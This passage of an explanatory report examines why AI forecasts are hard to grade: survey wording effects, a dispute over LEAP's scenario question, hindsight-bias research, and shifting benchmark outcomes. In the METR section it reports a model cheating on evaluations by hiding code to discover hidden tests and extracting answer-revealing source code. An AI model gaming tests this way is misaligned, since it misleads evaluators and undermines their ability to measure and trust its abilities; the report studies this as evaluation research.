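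The year by which these 49 people gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift was not statistically significant. The later date could suggest that AI had progressed more slowly than they expected, but a forecast can also move later when nobody has changed their mind. Someone who gives the milestone the same small chance every year will always say that it is, for example, 46 years away, so after three years their date will be three years later. That effect could account for about three of the 14 years.

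In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also asked a new group of 296 researchers when machines would beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Their combined forecast was 2060. The 2016 respondents' forecast, combined in the same way, was 2058, but for the harder milestone of beating human workers at all tasks. The similar dates therefore don't show that expectations were stable. On narrower milestones, researchers in 2019 expected much faster progress than those in 2016 had. A single answer of "faster" or "slower" could not have expressed both results. The date by which AI had a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034.

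LEAP was designed to follow the same people over time, and its first repeated question was about AI's effect on society. Panelists assigned probabilities for 2040 to the levels of a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities they assigned.

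The panelists answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, in LEAP's eighth wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose by only 0.07. Among the experts who took part both times, the share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

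Most individuals moved little. In the matched group, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one. Although large falls were almost as common as large rises, a rough check using the institute's figures suggests that the experts' average rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If individual changes follow a bell curve and 26% of them exceed one point, their standard deviation is about 0.9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the number of superforecasters on the panel as 60, so at least 204 of the 264 must be experts. An average over that many people should vary by only about 0.06 through chance, and the experts' rise was three times as large.

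The rise is therefore probably real, but it's hard to interpret as a pace of progress. The steps on Silver's scale have no fixed size, and the question mixes what AI will be able to do with how people will use it. Panelists who have answered questions about AI every month for most of a year may also think about it differently from experts who haven't.

### How wording changes the answer

In the AI Impacts surveys, the organisers randomly assign respondents to one of two ways of forecasting a milestone. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes both for high-level machine intelligence. With fixed probabilities, respondents give the number of years until they think it will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. With fixed years, they give the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats ask for three points on the same curve of probability over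 time, so they should produce roughly the same forecast.

People who received fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who received fixed years put it 34 years away. Formats were assigned at random, so the gap comes from the format rather than the people. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019, when fixed probabilities led to timelines 57% shorter.

An even larger gap appeared when AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. The question was when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the one for tasks. This gap is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close.

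| Question in the 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, fixed probabilities | 17 |
| All tasks, fixed years | 34 |
| All tasks, both formats combined | 24 |
| All occupations, both formats combined | 93 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the tasks and occupations groups. They point out that people in the occupations group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

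These effects make it difficult to say what researchers as a group expected. If machines can do every task in 2047, AI will have been slower than researchers expected in 2023 according to their fixed-probability answers, which point to 2040, but faster according to their fixed-year answers, which point to 2057. Comparisons between surveys are safer, because AI Impacts used both formats each time. Even the fixed-year answers in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years that both formats combined gave in 2022.

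### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The organisers asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues first reported these predicted shares as probabilities, with the average expert giving a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

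In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario contained a lot of progress and that respondents could not choose less. Bouchard feared that this would pull their answers upwards, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard also cited an earlier survey by the same institute, on the risk of human extinction by 2100, as evidence that wording can affect answers enormously. The median was 5% among respondents who answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

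One of the report's authors replied under the post that very small probabilities pose a special measurement problem. The author also argued that "best match" covers anything below the slow scenario, and that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some panelists even thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Other LEAP questions, including the one with Silver's scale, left more room for low expectations. These answers are reasonable, but finding out how people would have responded to a lower starting point would take a second version of the question. The labels are also a problem, because a panelist who chooses "slow" in 2030 will be comparing AI with what the organisers imagined in 2025, which may be quite different from what the panelist expected.

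Bouchard later added a second objection, that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much this could matter. In an example close to titotal's, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

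$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.36,$$

so someone who believes in a 23% chance should answer 36%. Even this depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards the average of the possible outcomes. If the penalty were simply the distance from the outcome, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. titotal doubted that many people did such calculations in the middle of a long survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread the question.

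The institute asked about the panel so that it could score the forecasts in 2030 by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, argued that even when a respondent will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to learn what that person expects their peers to conclude. titotal replied that a single number can't separate a respondent's opinion about progress from their opinion about the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel is reliable, or that the panel will answer at random. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking separately what the panel will say.

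By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In the corrected wording, the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest. The problem still limits what anyone can learn from this question in 2030. If 60% of the panel chooses "rapid" then, the result will show that the experts of 2025 underestimated the vote, but not how likely they thought rapid progress was.

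### Overconfidence before any outcome

Half of the questions in Carlini's survey were yes-or-no, and respondents gave a probability for each. For the other half, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. In one of these, they forecast the percentage of participants in a well-known programming contest that the best AI system would beat.

Carlini published the survey in November 2024, with questions about 2027 and 2030. By February 2025 it was too early to grade the answers, but Carlini (2025) concluded in *AI forecasting retrospective* that his respondents were probably overconfident. He had plotted their ranges for the programming question and found that any result would fall outside at least half of them. If the respondents were calibrated, only about one range in ten would miss.

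Suppose that five of ten people answer 60% to 80% and the other five answer 85% to 99%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least five people will be wrong whatever the result is. A result of 70%, for example, would prove the second five wrong, and a result of 50% would prove everyone wrong. We can therefore tell that the group is too confident before we know the result, but we can't yet tell which people are mistaken or whether AI will exceed their expectations.

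Carlini reported that respondents were consistently overconfident across all the questions, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. A single question would be weak evidence, since good forecasters who rely on the same information will sometimes all be wrong. Some respondents may have given the range they found most plausible without checking that they were 90% sure of it. The respondents were also readers of his website who chose to take part, so the result may not hold for AI researchers in general.

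The method can detect overconfidence only when people disagree. If all ten had answered 70% to 75%, they could all have been right, and Carlini would have had to wait for the outcome to learn whether such narrow ranges were justified. He offered to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 with their original answers and how accurate those answers had been, because he thought it was hard to remember what had seemed impossible only a few years earlier.

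## How memory changes earlier expectations

Carlini had good reason to doubt his respondents' memories. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to recall their forecasts of diplomatic visits, elections and tennis matches, and have found that people tend to remember those forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. Someone who gave 20% to an event that then happened may remember having said 40%.

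People are often right to change their minds after seeing an outcome. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so blue seems 50% likely on the next draw. If the fifth ball is blue, the person should conclude that blue was probably somewhat more likely than that. But they would be wrong to believe they had thought so before the fifth draw.

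### The first experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, the students read a description of roughly 150 words of an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the description. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of those groups read something false. All five groups then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the description.

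Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% probability on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across several events and groups of students. In every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the description was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

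In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students the supposed outcome of an event and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told. In the third, students who had been told the outcome guessed how those who had not been told would answer, and the gap was 8.7 points. People make the same kind of guess when they decide that AI experts should have seen a breakthrough coming.

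Fischhoff and Beyth tested people who, unlike these students, had made forecasts of their own. The forecasts were about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the visits, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to fill in the questionnaire again with the same numbers or, where they had forgotten a number, the one they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

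For events that they believed had happened, 74% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Random errors would have put this figure at about 50%. The figure was 67% two weeks after the forecast and 84% after three to six months, but this difference is only borderline statistically significant. For events that students believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had, which is close to chance.

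These are percentages of people, so they don't show how much each memory changed. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. According to these lines, a student who had given an event a 30% chance would remember giving it about 65% if they believed it had happened and 26% if they believed it had not.

The students had been surprised fairly often. By their own account of what happened, 10% of the events they had given no chance took place, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had taken place. Students who relied on these memories would have concluded that they understood international politics better than they did.

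### How large the bias usually is

Two reviews have combined the results of many such experiments. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. This corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found a similar average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If judgements follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't.

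Both reviews found larger effects for trivia questions than for other material. Predictions about AI concern real events, so the smaller effects are probably the better guide. However, Roese and Vohs (2012) report in their review *Hindsight Bias* that the bias grows with time after the event, and people often look back on AI forecasts years later.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiments and two failed ones. The successful attempt, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. After one of the failed attempts, in 2025, the investigators concluded that the original result may be hard to reproduce. These attempts tested how people judge events in a written description, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people remember their own forecasts.

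Some memories of real forecasts move much further than the averages suggest. Ash (2006), in *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, recounts a study by Sanna and Schwarz of the 2000 American presidential election. Students had predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote by an average of 4.45 percentage points. According to Ash, he won it by 0.35. Afterwards, the students remembered predicting an average margin of 0.58, so their average memory had moved 94% of the way from the prediction to the result.

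### What a shifted memory does to a percentile

Suppose the longest time horizon of any AI system is 5 hours in January, and a forecaster called Omar predicts what it will be at the end of the year. His median is 20 hours and his 80th percentile is 40 hours, but the outcome is 80 hours. On a lognormal curve like the one for Cotra's forecast, 80 hours is about 1.68 standard deviations above the median, at about the 95th percentile.

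Omar never wrote this forecast down. By the end of the year, his memory of the median has moved 30% of the way towards the outcome on a log scale, to about 30 hours. If he remembers his uncertainty correctly, the outcome is $0.7 \times 1.68 \approx 1.18$ standard deviations above the median he remembers. An outcome at least this high has about a 12% chance under the forecast he remembers, compared with about 5% under his real one.

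The table shows other shifts, including one as large as the shift in the election study. The pace ratio is measured in doublings. Omar's real median implied that the time horizon would double twice from 5 hours, but it doubled four times.

| Shift towards the outcome | Remembered median | Placement of the outcome | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 hours | 95th percentile | 2.0 |
| 10% | 23 hours | 94th percentile | 1.8 |
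| 30% | 30 hours | 88th percentile | 1.5 |
| 50% | 40 hours | 80th percentile | 1.3 |
| 94% | 74 hours | 54th percentile | 1.0 |

In every row, AI moved faster than Omar remembers expecting. Hindsight bias shifts remembered expectations towards the outcome, which makes a surprise smaller but does not reverse its direction. It therefore distorts the judgment "faster than I expected" less than it distorts a percentile or a pace ratio.

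The calculation assumes that the whole forecast distribution moves together. If Omar misremembers his median as 30 hours but correctly remembers his 80th percentile as 40, he will seem to have been much more certain than he was. The same outcome then falls above the 99th percentile, so a partly accurate memory can make it seem more surprising than it was.

This distortion can hide overconfidence when people judge their calibration from memory. Suppose Omar makes many forecasts, each with a spread 30% too narrow. A histogram of where outcomes fell within his written forecasts would have the U shape of an overconfident forecaster. But if he remembers each median as 30% closer to the outcome than it was, the two errors cancel and he looks perfectly calibrated, so he would see no reason to widen his next forecasts.

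### "I said it", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. Memory distortion is a false memory of one's earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"), inevitability is a belief about the world ("it had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen"). They cite experiments suggesting that the levels can vary separately, but call this evidence sparse.

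AI systems won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Suppose someone remembers having given this a 40% chance, but an old message of theirs says 10%. The message shows that their memory is distorted. They may also think the medals were inevitable, given how fast the systems were improving. The message can't refute that, because it records what they believed, and the true chance may have been higher. It also can't fully refute them if they admit to having said 10% but claim to have sensed that the true chance was higher.

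People who say that AI has not surprised them are often claiming that they could have predicted its progress. They may be right, but finding a recent breakthrough easy to understand is weak evidence that they could have predicted it.

### Why memories move

Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight bias*, explain the shift as a by-product of learning. They argue that people who try to recall an old judgement reconstruct it from what they know now, which the outcome has changed. Roese and Vohs add that news of an outcome strengthens memories that fit it, while memories that don't fit stay inactive. When Omar tries to reconstruct his January forecast, he may easily recall the impressive new systems he had read about and forget his reasons for doubting that progress would continue.

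Fischhoff and Beyth suggested a related process in which people start from how likely the event seems now and adjust towards their earlier, less informed view. They usually adjust too little, so the probability they remember falls between their old belief and their present one.

People also look for causes, and an outcome with a simple explanation soon seems inevitable. Roese and Vohs report that people show more hindsight bias when they have a better story about the outcome. "The company found a better training method" is a simple explanation, but it leaves out the methods that looked just as promising and failed. Hindsight bias also depends on how easily people can think of reasons. In several experiments, people who had to think of two reasons for an outcome showed more of it than people who had to think of ten. The difficulty of finding ten reasons seems to make people less sure that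 the outcome was predictable.

Finally, people may want to believe that they saw an outcome coming. Roese and Vohs describe two motives, a need to see the world as orderly and a wish to think well of oneself. The second can make people either overstate or understate what they foresaw. After a failure under their own control, people tend to excuse themselves by saying that they could never have seen it coming. After an event they only watched, such as an election or a match, they tend to say that they knew what would happen. If the same holds for AI, commentators will overstate how much they foresaw, and managers who failed to prepare will understate it.

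Hindsight bias probably comes more from how people process information than from motive. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the bias was asymmetric and took this as a sign that information processing is the main cause. Students who predicted the outcomes of Nixon's trips had little to gain from misremembering their predictions, but most of their memories shifted anyway.

### When the outcome is a shock

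A sufficiently surprising outcome may reverse hindsight bias. Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, claimed that after unexpected events people recall having expected something further from the outcome than they really did. Mark and Mellor (1994), in *We don't expect it happened*, objected that the participants had rated the quality of products instead of the likelihood of events, and might have rated one product low simply because another had impressed them. Mazursky and Ofir defended their claim in *"I knew it all along" under all conditions?* (1996). Ofir and Mazursky (1997), in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?*, reported three further experiments in which judgements showed the usual bias when surprise was low or moderate, and the reverse when it was high.

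Ash found that surprise made hindsight bias larger. He gave 133 students a story about a tennis match or an ancient battle, with equally good evidence for both sides. The students rated how likely each side was to win and then read the result. Some also read arguments that repeated the evidence for the winner, and others read arguments for the loser. When the students tried to recall their ratings a week later, their answers had moved towards the result by about 6 points on a 78-point scale. The shift was largest among those who had read arguments for the loser, who also found the result most surprising. Ash had included this group because its shift should have been the smallest if surprise weakens or reverses the bias.

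The two sets of findings may be compatible, because a win by one of two evenly matched players is never a shock. Roese and Vohs conclude from the wider research that surprise increases hindsight bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Explanations of a new AI result usually appear within days, so people may at first exaggerate how little they expected the result and later exaggerate how much they expected it. If there had been no record of the 8% chance Christiano gave to an AI winning a gold medal, he could have remembered it afterwards as "practically impossible" or as "quite possible", and the two memories would have been about equally honest.

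### Experts

It is unclear whether expertise reduces hindsight bias, even though experts make better forecasts and have more reason to remember them. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with the task. According to Roese and Vohs, a later review by Guilbault and colleagues used a stricter definition of expertise and found no relation between expertise and bias.

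Roese and Vohs find a baseball experiment by Gray, Beilock and Carr particularly convincing. Expert and novice players swung real bats at a simulated ball and predicted where each hit would land. After seeing where it landed, they tried to recall their prediction. Over dozens of attempts, the experts' memories of their predictions shifted less towards the actual landing point than the novices' did.

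Roese and Vohs suggest that expertise helps only where feedback is clear and frequent, as it is for weather forecasters and chess players. Political experts, judges and stockbrokers get less feedback of this kind. AI researchers are somewhere in between, because they see benchmark results every few weeks but may wait decades to learn whether their predictions about machines that can do every human job were right.

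Expertise may make one part of hindsight bias worse. Experts can quickly explain almost any result in their field, and they can mistake that ease for having foreseen the result. Roese and Vohs therefore expect experts to remember their forecasts more accurately than novices do, but to overestimate more how foreseeable events were. Direct evidence for this was still lacking when they wrote. They also cite a study in which investment bankers with more hindsight bias earned less than their colleagues. Philip Tetlock, who studies how well political experts forecast, thought humility about past predictions might be essential for making realistic ones in future.

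### What helps

*Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends writing predictions down in advance, but forecasters must also look up what they wrote. The students in the Nixon experiment had written down their probabilities but later had to recall them from memory. Fischhoff and Beyth compared them with students who had made no forecasts and who reconstructed afterwards what they would have said. The bias was about as common in both groups, so making a forecast seems to give little protection.

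Panel surveys such as LEAP avoid this problem. Their organisers could also measure hindsight bias about AI directly by asking panelists to recall their first answers before showing them those answers.

Writing down the reasons for a forecast may help people remember it. Roese and Vohs cite evidence that people remember a judgement better if they think about it more thoroughly when they make it. Written reasons also preserve information that a numerical forecast leaves out. For example, one sentence of reasons would have settled what Cotra meant by her forecast of an AI-written mathematics paper.

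People who have no record of what they expected can try to imagine how things could have gone differently. In an experiment by Arkes and colleagues, physicians learned a patient's correct diagnosis and then judged how likely each candidate diagnosis had been. Those who first gave a reason for every candidate showed less hindsight bias, though some remained. Roese and Vohs consider this method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias, by any method, did not show smaller effects on average.

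The method can also backfire. Ash describes a study by Sanna and colleagues in which listing two reasons for the alternative outcome made no significant difference, and listing ten increased the bias. People who struggle to find a tenth reason may decide that the alternative was never plausible. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend stopping at two or three reasons.

They give similar advice about pictures. In one experiment, an animation of a traffic accident more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram. They suggest removing part of the data behind a picture to see whether the conclusion changes. Someone who looks at a graph of AI progress and feels that the latest result was obvious can cover every point that came after their old forecast and redraw the line.

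## Deciding how much progress has been made

To check an old forecast, a forecaster needs an outcome to compare it with. That outcome can change, because testers may score the same AI system in several ways, correct a benchmark or run it with different software. People also change their minds about which achievements count as progress.

### Three time horizons for one system

In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

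METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated results with them excluded and with them counted as successes. The last column of the table shows where each result falls in Cotra's January forecast, using the lognormal curve fitted earlier. This is only an illustration, because Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of December, while these results are for one system in June.

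| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Placement in Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 9th percentile |
| Thrown out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 96th percentile |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – | Above the 99th percentile |

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even under a single scoring method, each confidence interval covers most of Cotra's forecast. The first runs from below her 1st percentile to her 80th, and the second from her 14th to far above her 99th. The upper end of the second, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

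None of the three methods is obviously right. A system that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. But the system might have solved the task without cheating if the answer had not been available, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and instructions affects how often a system cheats. Two testers with the same tasks and scoring method could therefore get different time horizons if they phrased the instructions differently.

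How METR counts cheating matters a great deal for Cotra's forecast. METR had already measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Under the standard method, Sol did not beat that record, so the test did not change how her forecast was faring. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the result as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. If METR had counted the cheating as success, Sol would have set a record of over 270 hours, far above Cotra's range with six months still to go.

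METR concluded from benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading systems. This approach is sensible for judging whether a new system is dangerous, but it is less helpful to a forecaster asking whether AI has departed from the trend, because METR used the trend to decide which readings were plausible.

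### Benchmarks that change after the forecast

FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, which runs it, once had reviewers recheck a random sample of the problems and estimated that about one in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version the following month, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

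Suppose an AI system can solve 60% of the problems, but a third of all the problems have a wrong answer on file. The system will score about 40%, because Epoch will mark it wrong on a third of the problems it solves. Once Epoch corrects the answers, the same system will score 60%. A forecast of 50% would be too high before the correction and too low after it, although AI had not changed. With a third of the answers wrong, even a perfect system would have scored only about 67%, so the 75% that LEAP's median expert forecast by 2030 would have been nearly impossible.

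Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised AI systems' scores, but Backlist's short news item *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that their ranking stayed broadly similar. Forecasts about which company would lead are therefore still fairly easy to check. To check a forecast of the score, someone has to run new systems on the old problems, errors included, or estimate what the forecaster would have predicted for the corrected ones.

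Flawed tests can also lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming problems from real software projects, by rejecting correct solutions. In a forecasting survey, the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual figure was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the gap, because analyses at the time put the error rate at 5% to 10%, which would still allow a score of 90% or more.

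That conclusion depends on the error rate. If flawed tests rejected every correct solution to 15% of the problems, no honest system could score above 85%, and a forecast of 88% would have been too high however good AI became. Epoch had also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many systems it tested. The median forecaster therefore expected one system to solve slightly more problems than all of those systems combined, and may have misjudged the benchmark more than AI progress.

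Some benchmarks change without a new version number. OSWorld tests whether AI can do simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks rely on live websites. Epoch first graded the survey's OSWorld forecasts against a best score of 66.3%, and later replaced that score with 72.6%.

The starting score and the final score can also come from different testers. The same survey told people that OpenAI's o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own tests. The organisers graded the forecasts using Epoch's tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. Someone who expected a gain of 16 points would have forecast 40%, but the same gain from Epoch's starting score would give about 35%.

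### The same test with different software

A benchmark result also depends on the harness, the software that connects an AI system to the test and controls what it can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

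The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's systems and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own systems. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning Astra did on each move. At the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

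Suppose someone had forecast the best ARC-AGI-3 score for the end of 2026 with a median of 40% and an 80th percentile of 70%. If we fit a bell curve in log-odds, 62.7% falls at about the 73rd percentile, a mild surprise, and 99.9% falls far above the 99th. ARC Prize plans to report both results from now on because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter shows what a system can do with the tools its developer made for it. Forecasters who wrote only "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" before September did not specify which they meant.

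OpenAI had raised the issue before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. Letting the model keep its reasoning and compress its history tripled those scores. Some of what looks like a sudden jump in ability may therefore be ability that earlier tests missed.

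Comparisons between systems are misleading if the systems are tested with different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

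### When an achievement stops counting

Even when everyone accepts a score, they may no longer think it means much. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the AI effect as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then to decide that it doesn't. The paper traces the idea to a 1948 report in which Alan Turing observed that people have little temptation to see intelligence in a machine whose behaviour they can explain and predict.

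The AI effect makes progress look smaller to people who judge it by a general impression. When AI has moved quickly, hindsight bias makes it look smaller still, because people remember expecting more than they did. Someone who in 2015 thought that beating a Go champion would take real intelligence may now remember expecting the win, and may also think it took only calculation.

Lowering one's opinion of an achievement can be a reasonable response to evidence. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that AI systems often solve tasks without having general intelligence, and that people then stop regarding those tasks as AI problems. AlphaGo, for example, disproved the belief that only a generally intelligent machine could play Go well. People who had held that belief were right to conclude that winning at Go is weaker evidence of intelligence than they had thought, but they would be wrong to claim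 that the idea of a machine winning had never impressed them.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for a related effect in experiments. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they had noticed that conversations about AlphaGo soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. They listed 20 human attributes, including ten that AI arguably shares, such as using language and logic, and ten that are distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, beliefs or relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed that respondents saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the first ten and a large one on the others.

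About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. They rated the attributes that AI shares, such as logic, no lower than those who read about trees did, though Santoro and Monin had expected lower ratings.

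Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report the same pattern in all four of their experiments, which had nearly 5,000 participants in total. They ran the experiments in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and they wonder whether people who now use such systems every day would still react this way.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find the drop that Santoro and Monin had expected. Their first experiment had three groups, with 240 people in total, recruited on a Chinese survey platform. One group read that robots, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, had become remarkably capable of thinking and acting, another read that robots were still primitive, and the third read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, such as planning and communication, from 1 (more essential for robots)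 to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 in the group that read about capable robots, 5.20 in the group that read about primitive ones and 5.01 in the group that read nothing. The first two groups differed by 0.59 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 350 people, gave a similar result.

The two teams may disagree because they asked different questions. On Xu and colleagues' scale, a person can move towards the robot end because planning now seems less important to humans or more important to robots. Someone who has just read that robots are good at planning has an obvious reason to think it more important to robots. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and found no drop in importance.

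Neither team asked people to judge AI progress, so the experiments are only indirect evidence that people dismiss an achievement after a machine manages it. A more direct test would ask people which achievements would impress them, wait until AI had managed some, and ask again.

Organisations can guard against the AI effect by stating in advance what a success would prove. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence. When Astra achieved such a score, ARC Prize could decline to call Astra generally intelligent without changing its standard. ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games the AI could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize acknowledged this expectation had been wrong.

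### Better at tests, but how useful?

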